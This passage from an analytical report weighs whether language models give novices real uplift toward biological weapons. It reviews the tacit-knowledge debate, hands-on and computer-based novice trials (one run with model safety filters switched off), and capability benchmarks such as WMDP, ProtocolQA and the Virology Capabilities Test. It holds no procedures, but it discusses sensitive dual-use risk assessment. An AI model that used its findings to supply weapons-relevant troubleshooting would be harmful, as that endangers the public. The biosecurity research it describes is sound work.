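The Glasgow team learned several things by watching their visitor. They had been pumping air out of the apparatus for about two and a half hours before each run, while the visitor pumped for half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum until the final measurements. The visitor also hung the crystal from a very short thread, which a published diagram did show, but a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. Most importantly, the team learned to keep making tiny changes for days before believing a disappointing result.

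The visits also gave them confidence. They once spent three weeks trying 20 arrangements on a single crystal, then heard from Moscow that it was not as good as they had been told. They carried on because they had seen how carefully the Russian physicist worked. Someone working from a procedure recited by a model has no such reason to persist. After repeated failures, they cannot easily tell whether they are making a mistake or part of the model's output is fabricated.

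Collins attributes only part of the 20-year delay to tacit knowledge. Much of what the Glasgow team learned would fit into a few sentences, and Collins suggests that slightly fuller experimental reports would make results easier to reproduce. The case supports the existence of a barrier between written instructions and a result, but much of it was information that nobody had thought to write down.

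Weapons programmes provide evidence on a larger scale. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet production site whose staff had detailed protocols and samples from the institute that designed a weapon, but could not reproduce the weapon until some of the designers came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to local conditions took three years of experiments, and the whole effort took five. The staff were professionals with a state's resources, and they understood much more than a novice with a text would.

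*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) draws on this research and on similar work by Kathleen Vogel. Studies of the American, Soviet and Iraqi programmes found that each stage, from research to testing, needed different people and its own way of organizing them. A text that covers one stage well may therefore be of little help with the whole project. But state programmes had to produce on a scale that a small group might not attempt, so their difficulties are not a direct guide to those other users would face.

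### The case that the barrier is low

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey (2025) reject the assumption that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. They argue that safety assessments based on this assumption create a false sense of security. They propose replacing the vague idea of tacit knowledge with a list of things a person must do to complete a technical project, and asking whether a model can describe each of them in words. After conversations with three models from 2024, they judged the models' guidance on a hazardous task to be accurate.

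They also discuss an attacker with no formal scientific training who completed a demanding technical project, relying heavily on online sources. But *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of their paper, points out that following written instructions was not enough, because the attacker had to choose among alternatives and repeatedly solve unexpected problems. The case is good evidence that a determined person can complete such a project without formal training, but much weaker evidence that a recited text is sufficient, since the attacker did the troubleshooting.

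Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgment is a barrier for novices. But they say critics wrongly treat it and basic laboratory skills as one obstacle. They arrange the skills by how long people take to learn them. The baking examples in this table are added for comparison.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn | Similar skill in baking |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Weighing and kneading |
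| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | Baking a loaf from start to finish |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months | Spotting dough that has risen too long |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | Adjusting a recipe for a different oven and flour |
| Diagnosing undocumented failures | Years | Finding out why a familiar recipe has suddenly stopped working |

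Those who argue that ordinary people can learn the basic skills cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, and the thousands of students who enter a yearly biology competition. They also argue that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error and that some dangerous outcomes may not require expert judgment. However, most of those graduates learned with teachers and working equipment, so their numbers are weaker evidence of what someone could learn alone.

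Models can express some tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test with questions meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field or without hands-on experience. Every model tested scored above 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Because the test had never been published, the models could not have memorized its questions. They could still have read the same facts elsewhere, and choosing the right remedy from a list is easier than working out what is wrong in a laboratory.

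*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tries more directly to write down unwritten knowledge. It uses models to find patterns in experts' decisions and turn them into explicit steps for novices. This could help because experts often cannot explain their own reasoning, but the method applies only to decisions and requires a record of what the experts did.

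### Answers to the critics

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that such arguments define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of tips that experts could put into words. Some people do essential things without noticing, and pass the habit on only by working beside someone for a long time. A team can also have knowledge that no single member has, and much of it disappears when the team breaks up.

Automation may reduce the need for manual skill. Marris and colleagues object that kits and similar aids do not replace the know-how people get from trial and error or working with a master. Olvera expects robots to take over more of this work eventually, but writes that current automated laboratories need experts to calibrate them for each new workflow. A commenter with laboratory experience found Olvera's account slightly exaggerated and said that basic coordination and first-year university knowledge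 are enough for most of the handling it describes.

The barrier can also shrink without automation. In the sapphire paper, Collins describes how difficult procedures become routine when scientists learn what to tell one another, discover why a habit matters, spread skills through personal contact, or package the procedure so that others don't need the skill. Revill and Jefferson take the middle position that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. A procedure may therefore be easier to reproduce now than an old failure suggests.

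Both sides can cite trials with novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) warns that models' strong results on knowledge tests may overstate their effect in a physical laboratory. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) trace some of the same participants' failures to wrong choices made before the hands-on work, partly on a model's advice.

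Both sides accept that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure is hard for a novice. They disagree mainly about how often a malicious user would have to do it, and whether a model could do it for them. The answers will differ between projects, so a claim that tacit knowledge does or doesn't protect the public is too broad.

Whether a model that only recites can supply tacit knowledge depends more on the kind of knowledge than on the amount. The model can reproduce a baker's trick or a list of common faults if somebody has written it down and the training data contained it often enough. It can recite advice on kneading, but the cook still has to practise. When a fault is not on any list, somebody has to understand the procedure. Brent and McKelvey's argument is therefore a reason to worry mainly about models that can hold a useful conversation, and only partly about recall.

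### Whether recitation adds anything to what is already online

People often dismiss the risk from recall because a model can recite only what it learned from published text, which a user could have found without it. This argument is often right, as with a recipe printed on bags of flour. Even saving someone a two-day search would add little to a six-month project.

But a public text can still be hard to find, because the user may not know the right technical term or the text may be in an obscure collection. A model that recites it in answer to a loosely worded request saves the user a difficult search. As the previous sections showed, though, models probably reproduce such rare texts poorly unless a search tool supplies them.

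A model could also help by choosing among texts, since a search for a bread recipe returns hundreds, some of them bad. Picking the right version for a particular kitchen, or combining parts of several, takes comprehension. A model that only recites tends to reproduce the version its training data repeated most often, which may not be the best.

A recitation can also be worse than the original page. Online recipes often come with photographs, videos and comments from people who tried them, such as a warning that the loaf needed ten more minutes. Some of this is what Collins calls ostensive knowledge, which people can show but not put into words. A recitation leaves out the pictures and usually the comments, and may add invented details. The cook also loses the author's name and the date, which could have helped them decide whether to trust the recipe.

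Published assessments do not settle how much recall adds. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI enabled biological threats* notes that some assessments of language models have been alarming, while others found them roughly equivalent to an internet search. In Anthropic's planning trials, people with a model did much better than people with only the internet. But the model could explain, compare and criticize as well as recite, so the trials cannot show which of these abilities caused the improvement.

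An experiment with three groups could distinguish between these hypotheses. One group would have only the internet, another would also have a correct and complete text, and the third would have the internet and a model that could discuss the task. The difference between the first two groups would measure the most that perfect recitation could add, and comparing the third group with the second would show whether help with understanding added more. Researchers could use a harmless task, such as baking an unfamiliar bread, and test both novices and professional bakers. If the bakers gained much more from the text than the novices, that would support the second hypothesis.

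## What trials with novices have found

Nobody appears to have run the three-group experiment. Published trials usually have two groups, one with language models and one without, and most of the participants are novices. These trials are the best evidence so far of how much a model helps someone with little skill of their own.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest hands-on trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026. Models already scored very well on written tests. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The researchers wanted to know whether novices could use such answers to get results in the lab.

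One trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, followed by 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

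The tasks used low-risk materials and modelled parts of the work of making a virus. Participants first practised measuring small volumes of liquid. They then had three core tasks: cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), an assembly task in which they chose components from a set and joined them, and a production task. A measurement task came last. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

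| Task | Succeeded with models and internet | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Production | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row was the main measure, and it represents only nine people, four with models and five without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* expresses the comparison as a risk ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by the other's:

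risk ratio = 5.2% / 6.6% ≈ 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean the models made no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. One or two lucky participants would have changed which group came out ahead.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecast success rates were 12% without models and 27% with them. Both were too high, so the forecasters had misjudged the difficulty of the work as well as the value of the models.

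The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but only weak evidence for or against a moderate one.

The core figure also shows how much individuals differed. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others, about 2% of the model group and 1% of the internet group would have succeeded at all three. The actual figures were several times higher, partly because participants had to make progress in cell culture before they could try the production task. But the same capable people also seem to have done well at several tasks. In the cell culture task, participants who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning succeeded more often. Those who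 used the models more did not do reliably better.

### Signs of a modest benefit

Models seem to have helped most clearly with cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The P value was 0.059, so if models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time, just above the conventional limit of 5%. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a P value of 0.025. The researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one result near the limit is not very surprising. But people with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts, which makes a real benefit more likely.

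After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so anything from a loss of about a quarter to a gain of about 160% is plausible. They estimated an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive.

Participants with models also got further. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the share of participants who completed a step was larger in the model group for every step except one, the end of the assembly task. Getting further matters because a person who has reached a late stage may only need more time. However, the steps are not independent, because anyone who never started a task also missed every later step in it, so an early lead carries through.

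The transcripts suggest that models were better at some kinds of help than others. Participants obtained usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, a routine that varies little between laboratories and has been written down many times. In the assembly task, the model had to examine the particular components on offer and work out which ones would fit together, and it often got this wrong. Participants who used models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to request the right ones.

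Between the second and eighth weeks, the group with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a tool. Participants could have sent the models photographs of their own work, but 40% never did.

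Participants had some advantages over a malicious user. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything or connect the tasks into one project. But unlike a malicious user, they could work only during the sessions and could not study at home or ask another person for help.

### Wrong plans and unskilled hands

In the assembly task, 60 people in the model group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct. Only 12 people then succeeded. At first, this looked like a failure of hands-on skill, because nearly everyone seemed to have known what to do.

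Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the laboratory notebooks and found that this was wrong. Many participants had requested several components, of which the right ones were only some, and had then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis counted what each person actually used in their last attempt:

| Stage of the assembly task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Entered the trial | 77 |
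| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used a workable combination in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people, 31 were following a plan that would have failed even if an expert had carried it out. Among the 48 who requested materials and did not succeed, these 31 had unworkable plans, and the other 17 had a workable plan but could not carry it out. Counting only people with a workable plan raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29).

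Choosing the components required no manual skill. Participants could do it at a computer with the necessary information in front of them, and one would expect a language model to be most useful for this kind of problem. However, the transcripts showed that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Much of the failure that people had attributed to poor manual skill therefore came from the models' analysis, or from conversations in which the models did not get the information they needed. This also changes how the trial bears on the dispute over tacit knowledge, because participants with a wrong plan never find out whether their manual skill is sufficient.

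If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, roughly 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That is about 32% of the whole model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the rest, and so better at the lab work too. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how many of the others would have failed anyway.

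Participants could also have ended up with a wrong plan by misreading a correct answer or leaving out information the model needed. The internet group faced the same choices without a model and did slightly better at the task as a whole, so poor advice from the models may have offset any help they gave.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 avoid several serious errors that the trial's models made and handle poorly written prompts much better. The second improvement could matter as much as the first, since novices often don't know which details to mention. Judging from the models' advice, the researchers expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. But better advice would not prevent the failures of the 17 people whose plans were already sound, except where a model could also help them work out what had gone wrong.

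### Tests on a computer

Novices gained much more from models when the whole task was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a study with 57 participants and eight sets of biology problems. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with models and working with only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks.

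Overall, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as making novices 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the ratio is

odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)]

With *p*₁ = 0.17 and *p*₂ = 0.05, the odds ratio is about 3.9, close to 4.16 given that both percentages are rounded. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. The difference between the two measures is modest here, but it grows as success becomes more common. If accuracy had risen from 50% to 80%, the odds ratio would be 4, although people would have been right only 1.6 times as often.

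The gain is still large. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical article about the study, correctly objects that the novices' accuracy remained low even with models, but the scoring was strict. On several of the tests, participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Someone guessing at random would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten. Novices who score 17% on such questions can still have a fair amount of partial knowledge.

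On one test of troubleshooting in virology, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts with only the internet scored 22.2%, but they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half, which gave the novices an advantage. On a test of general laboratory technique, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%.

The models alone scored 49.2% on that same test, nearly twice the score of the novices using them. A novice could have done better by copying the model's answers. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but checking doesn't help much when the person knows far less than the model. Participants were also overconfident. When those with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models.

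### The test in which models added nothing

The longest test, a planning exercise in several parts that took up to 13 hours, did not show these gains. The group without models scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In this test, the researchers gave everyone the published paper the exercise was based on. They suggest that this explains the result, because participants no longer had to find the right source, only interpret it. The comparison is unusually relevant to recall because it resembles two of the groups in the proposed experiment, one with a correct text and one with the same text and a model to discuss it with. The text alone seems to have given participants most of the help a model could give, which would mean that much of the models' value lay in finding and supplying information.

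But the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Only about 15 people took the test. They had technical backgrounds and could program, so they may have been better at working through a difficult paper than most novices. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions and had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for the last part. The models sometimes refused to help. The group with models did better on one part of the test and worse on three others. Models could explain a text well and still produce a null result in such a small and uneven test.

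The test also covered only a written plan, not work at the bench.

### A medical parallel

The gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it also appears outside biology. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,300 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked them what condition might be the cause and what to do about it. Some used a language model, while a control group used whatever sources they preferred.

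When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and did not always adopt the models' correct suggestions.

A model can match a complete description of symptoms to a condition, but a person without medical training doesn't know which symptoms to mention, just as the novice baker can't tell that something is wrong with the dough. A doctor would ask about the missing symptoms. Whether a model asks the right questions depends on its understanding of the problem, which a test doesn't measure if it supplies all the facts at the start.

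The parallel is limited because Bean and colleagues tested models that were already old by 2026, in short conversations about imaginary illnesses. A malicious user could spend months on a project and learn from earlier mistakes. But participants in the Active Site trial had eight weeks, and those who used the models most still didn't do reliably better.

### How much the trials reveal about recall and comprehension

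None of these trials was designed to separate recall from comprehension. In the biology trials, both groups could use the internet, so they already had access to most of the published text that a model might recite. Any uplift over the internet therefore excludes much of the value of recall. The uplift is a mixture of faster searching, better choice of sources, explanation and analysis, and the overall success rates cannot show how much each contributed.

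The main result of the Active Site trial seems to count against the first hypothesis, that a model which only recites is less dangerous than one which also understands. Novices with texts and videos did about as well on the core tasks as novices who also had an assistant that could explain and troubleshoot. If explanation helped much, the second group should have done better.

The reanalysis weakens this objection. On the assembly task, many participants had an assistant that explained fluently but analysed the problem wrongly, so the trial did not compare text alone with text plus real understanding of that task. The models had done well on written troubleshooting questions that supplied the relevant facts in technical language, but in the trial the novices had to select and describe the relevant facts themselves. The results suggest that partial understanding, delivered through conversation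 with a novice, added little to what the internet already provided for this task in 2025.

The assembly task also shows a limit of pure recall. The right choice depended on the particular components the researchers had provided, so somebody had to analyse the case. Reciting a general procedure for joining components could not have identified which ones to use. In the internet group, 18% of people completed the task, so some managed this analysis by themselves. This fits the earlier finding that people can sometimes make up for a bare text with their own reasoning and repeated attempts.

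Recall is more likely to be enough for cell culture, because the work is routine and well documented. The model group may have done better there because participants quickly got clear instructions, which a model can provide largely from memory. It could equally have done better because participants asked follow-up questions about dying cells. The transcripts may contain evidence that would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could sort the models' messages into those that repeated standard instructions and those that diagnosed a participant's own problem, then check which came before a success. This would still not settle the question, because people whose cells are thriving have less reason to ask for a diagnosis.

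In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants named conceptual explanation as the most useful form of help in 35% of responses, finding information in 25%, and detecting errors in only 12%. In an automated analysis of the written answers, however, the share in which someone corrected a major error rose by 37 percentage points with models, while how often participants explained things independently did not clearly change. The estimate for error correction is very uncertain, with an interval from 6 to 67 points. If the estimate is roughly right, participants undervalued help with correcting errors, which improved their answers the most.

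The second hypothesis, about skilled users, remains untested. The experts in that study worked without models and served only as a comparison. None of these trials measured what an expert gains from a correct but hard-to-find text.

### Other trials and newer models

Hands-on trials are rare because they are slow and expensive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes one besides the Active Site trial, a pilot in which Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless procedure using either a reasoning model or only the internet. A pilot of this size can show whether a method works and where people get stuck, but not how large the uplift is.

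RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a later trial in computer security. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted security challenges, half of them with AI tools. The researchers compared participants at different skill levels, which makes the trial better suited to finding out who gains most from a model. The biology trials were too small or too uniform to make this comparison well. The results would not transfer directly to a laboratory, because a program usually shows within seconds whether an attempt has worked, as the control panel's lights did.

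All the models in the biology trials date from 2025 or earlier, and people have had more practice with language models since then. The success rates therefore show what novices achieved with those models at that time, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* warns against using them as a worst-case estimate. The estimate for the assembly task is the most likely to be out of date, because the models' errors of analysis caused much of the failure there.

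## What capability evaluations measure

Trials with human participants take months, and developers often have newer models by the time the results appear. Developers therefore rely heavily on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, to judge how dangerous its misuse could be. A model may be able to pass a test labelled "biology knowledge" or "troubleshooting" from memory alone, depending on how much of the work the questions leave to it.

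| What the question demands | Bread version | How a model that only recites would do | A mistake in reading the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a fact | Which of these four temperatures kills yeast? | Well, if its training data often stated the fact | Taking a high score to mean that the model could help a struggling baker |
| Recalling a procedure | Write out a recipe for rye bread | Well with a common recipe; with a rare one, it may invent details | Treating a recipe with one ruinous mistake as nearly perfect |
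| Finding an error | What is wrong with this recipe? | Well if it remembers the correct version, otherwise badly | Assuming that the model reasoned its way to the error |
| Troubleshooting | Why did this loaf come out flat? | Badly, unless some text lists that fault and its remedy | Assuming that a novice would describe the loaf as fully as the question does |
| Planning over many steps | Organize a new bakery's first month | Badly, because the plan depends on the premises, staff and budget | Treating a plausible plan as one that would work |

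Public tests hardly cover the recall of hazardous procedures, because the marking scheme would have to contain the procedure. Developers can set such questions privately and have specialists mark the answers. But a marking scheme that gives one point for each correct detail ignores how much each mistake matters, as does a test that counts edits.

### Recognizing facts about weapons

The best-known test of recognition is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology (1,273), chemistry (408) and computer security (1,987). Specialists considered how someone might misuse each field, then wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, resembles it or forms part of it. They left out anything too sensitive to publish.

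WMDP measures hazardous knowledge indirectly. It assumes that a model that knows the neighbouring facts probably knows the dangerous ones too. This assumption is reasonable for a model with ordinary training, because the same textbooks and papers tend to cover both. It is less reliable once a developer has tried to remove one kind of knowledge and keep the other.

In the original paper, GPT-4 answered 82% of the biology questions correctly, 65% of the chemistry questions and 55% of those on computer security. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, got 64% in biology. Some of these answers must have been lucky guesses. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its score *s* is

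*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

Solving for *k* gives 76% for GPT-4 in biology and 52% for Zephyr. Even these figures may be too high, since a model can often rule out an option that looks implausible. A model that always eliminated two of the four options and guessed between the other two would score 50% on average without knowing any of the answers.

Zephyr's score shows that the test requires little comprehension. A model of that size could recognize about half of the facts, yet models several times larger had trouble applying concepts they had just defined. In 2025, xAI reported that its Grok 4 model scored about 87% on the biology questions, compared with about 60% for human experts. Scores this high left so little room for improvement that researchers could no longer use WMDP to distinguish leading models. They still use it to check whether an attempt to remove knowledge has had any effect.

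A low score on WMDP can also mislead, because a model that never learned the facts might still understand a text that a search tool supplies. The edited model could still understand a text it was given, even though it had lost its ability to recite. WMDP gives the model no text, so it cannot detect this combination of poor recall and good comprehension.

### How familiar a model is with toxic compounds

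Some evaluations measure a model's predictions without asking it a question. *Is My Language Model a Biohazard?*, a 2025 study, measured how well twelve open models could predict the chemical structures of 2,000 compounds. Half of the compounds carried the international label for a health hazard.

The measure was perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of *n* tokens,

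perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln P(*z*ᵢ | *z*₁, …, *z*ᵢ₋₁))

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. If it gives each one a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens every time. Perfect predictions give a perplexity of 1.

All twelve models had lower perplexity for the toxic compounds than for the others. The study calls this a "systemic vulnerability" and suggests that the bias may help models with other tasks involving hazardous materials, but it did not test any such tasks. Low perplexity shows that a model can predict a compound's written structure well, but not that it can identify the compound as toxic, let alone describe how to make or use it.

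The difference in perplexity also has possible harmless explanations. Toxic substances appear in safety sheets, regulations and medical papers, so many of their structures probably occur more often in training data. The two sets of compounds may also differ in the length or regularity of their structures, which would affect perplexity regardless of toxicity. Similarly, a model could predict "yeast" more easily than "xanthan" in a list of baking ingredients without being able to explain how to bake with either.

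The finding is still relevant to recall because it suggests that the training data covers hazardous chemistry at least as well as harmless chemistry. One therefore cannot assume that models have seen little hazardous chemistry. Measuring what a user could do with a model's familiarity with the subject would take a different experiment.

### Finding an error in a protocol

LAB-Bench, which Laurent, Janizek and colleagues published in 2024, is a set of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about the practical work of biological research. For one part of it, ProtocolQA, the researchers introduced errors into published laboratory protocols by changing or omitting steps. Each question describes the poor result and asks which change would fix it. Most of LAB-Bench covers ordinary biology, but developers use ProtocolQA to judge risk because anyone attempting a hazardous procedure would also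 need to troubleshoot it.

Finding the error in an altered protocol tests comprehension in a person who has never seen the original. A language model may have memorized the original, and the test cannot distinguish recall from reasoning. Suppose a popular recipe tells the cook to let the dough rise for 90 minutes, and the altered version says nine. A model that has memorized the recipe can find the error by comparing the two versions, without knowing what happens to the dough in those 90 minutes. The answer options make this easier, since one of them is likely to restore the original step.

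The questions may also be in the training data. In the experiments for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a few participants came across full LAB-Bench questions on the web, and the researchers asked them not to look at the answers. That instruction would not work for a model already trained on those pages, because it may have learned the answers.

OpenAI made ProtocolQA harder by removing the answer options from 108 of its questions and requiring short written answers. In the original study, human experts chose the right option about 79% of the time. On OpenAI's version, 19 scientists with PhDs had a median score of 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. The drop can't be attributed entirely to the change of format, because the groups and the marking also differed. Still, many people who can recognize the right fix to a protocol evidently can't come up with it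 unaided. In early 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on the open version, close to the scientists' median and below their consensus score.

A model can still draw on memorized protocols when a test requires written answers. To address this, OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench, in which scientists wrote down procedures from their own laboratory work and substantially altered any that came from publications. Each of the 52 procedures has three questions about what went wrong. Twelve experts took the test, and their 80th percentile score was about 36%. A model that only recites should do badly because it has no memorized original to compare with, though it could still recognize a common mistake that many other protocols warn against.

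OpenAI still uses both tests. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences model, includes them alongside separate tests of biorisk knowledge and virology troubleshooting. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) A model that did well on the published protocols but poorly on the unpublished ones would look much like one that only recites, although the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty.

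### Troubleshooting in virology

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the most demanding of the three well-known tests. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) assembled 322 questions from expert virologists about practical laboratory problems. They looked for questions that specialists find difficult and a web search doesn't readily answer. Many depend on unwritten know-how or on interpreting an image.

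The model must pick out every true statement from a list to get any credit, as in the computer-based study of novices. For the human baseline, virologists answered questions matched to their specialties. They could use the internet but could not consult colleagues or language models. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, the best model in the original study, scored 43.8%.

Scores have since risen further. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same. SecureBio now gives the expert baseline as 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, an updated version that is harder to answer by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't account for much of its score on the first version.

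Astra's score is nearly three times that of the experts, but this does not mean that it knows three times as much. If someone judges each of *m* statements correctly with probability *q*, and the judgments are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is

score = *q*ᵐ

For questions with six statements, a score of 61% corresponds to *q* = 0.92, and a score of 21.6% to *q* = 0.77. By this rough calculation, the model is wrong about one statement in 13 and the expert about one in four or five. This is a large difference in reliability, though much smaller than the gap between the overall scores. The real difference also depends on how hard the statements are and how the experts used their 15 to 30 minutes per question.

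Recall alone would not be enough for a score like this unless the training data contained the relevant experience in much the same form. Many questions describe specific conditions, so a model has to work out which of the things it has read applies. Some may still depend on a single obscure fact that a specialist happens to know, and the test doesn't score those questions separately.

VCT also leaves out two parts of troubleshooting, because the question gives the relevant observations and the statements include the right explanation. The novices in the Active Site trial had to supply the observations themselves, and models that did well on VCT often gave them bad advice.

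In SecureBio's other tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did a little better than its predecessor on questions about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialized biological knowledge. A reader who saw only the VCT result might conclude that the model had improved throughout biology.

The scores also leave out any question the model refused to answer. SecureBio points out that they therefore measure what the model can do, not how much help a user would get with the safeguards in place. The help a user gets can differ greatly even between two versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to one underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. A test of what the model knows would apply to both, but an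 ordinary user can get less of that knowledge from Fable.

### Tests in the newest system cards

Developers used to rely heavily on the tests described so far. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 included WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench and a virology test from SecureBio, along with open-ended questions. The newest system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic add longer tasks, most of which a model could not complete by reciting memorized text.

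Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several of these evaluations. In one, called Bio-Probe, GPT-6.2 had to predict whether an experiment would support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from experiments that seven academics had done in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared publicly. The model cannot have memorized these results, so it has to apply what it knows about similar experiments. It might do this with a crude rule, such as assuming that plausible hypotheses are usually supported. With only 21 results, a few lucky predictions would also noticeably raise its score.

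In another test, EUREKA-Bench, a model must develop new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI grades each method's accuracy on data the model has not seen, and grades its novelty separately. The separate novelty grade is useful because a model could make accurate predictions by competently applying a well-known method, which would require some transfer but much less than inventing one.

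A simulated laboratory test by Sequitur Research comes closest to measuring planning over many steps. GPT-6.2 Astra had to design and carry out several weeks of work on three harmless organisms, with no human steering once it had started. The work included operating the instruments, interpreting the data and recovering from its own mistakes. A memorized protocol might get a model through the first steps, but a simulation in which errors can occur also tests whether the model notices and corrects them. The reliability model for the bread recipe represents this ability as the repair rate *r*, which a question-and-answer test barely measures.

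However, the simulation assumes an advanced and well-resourced facility. Someone in an improvised laboratory would lack many of those resources, and simulated equipment may be easier to handle than real equipment. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result.

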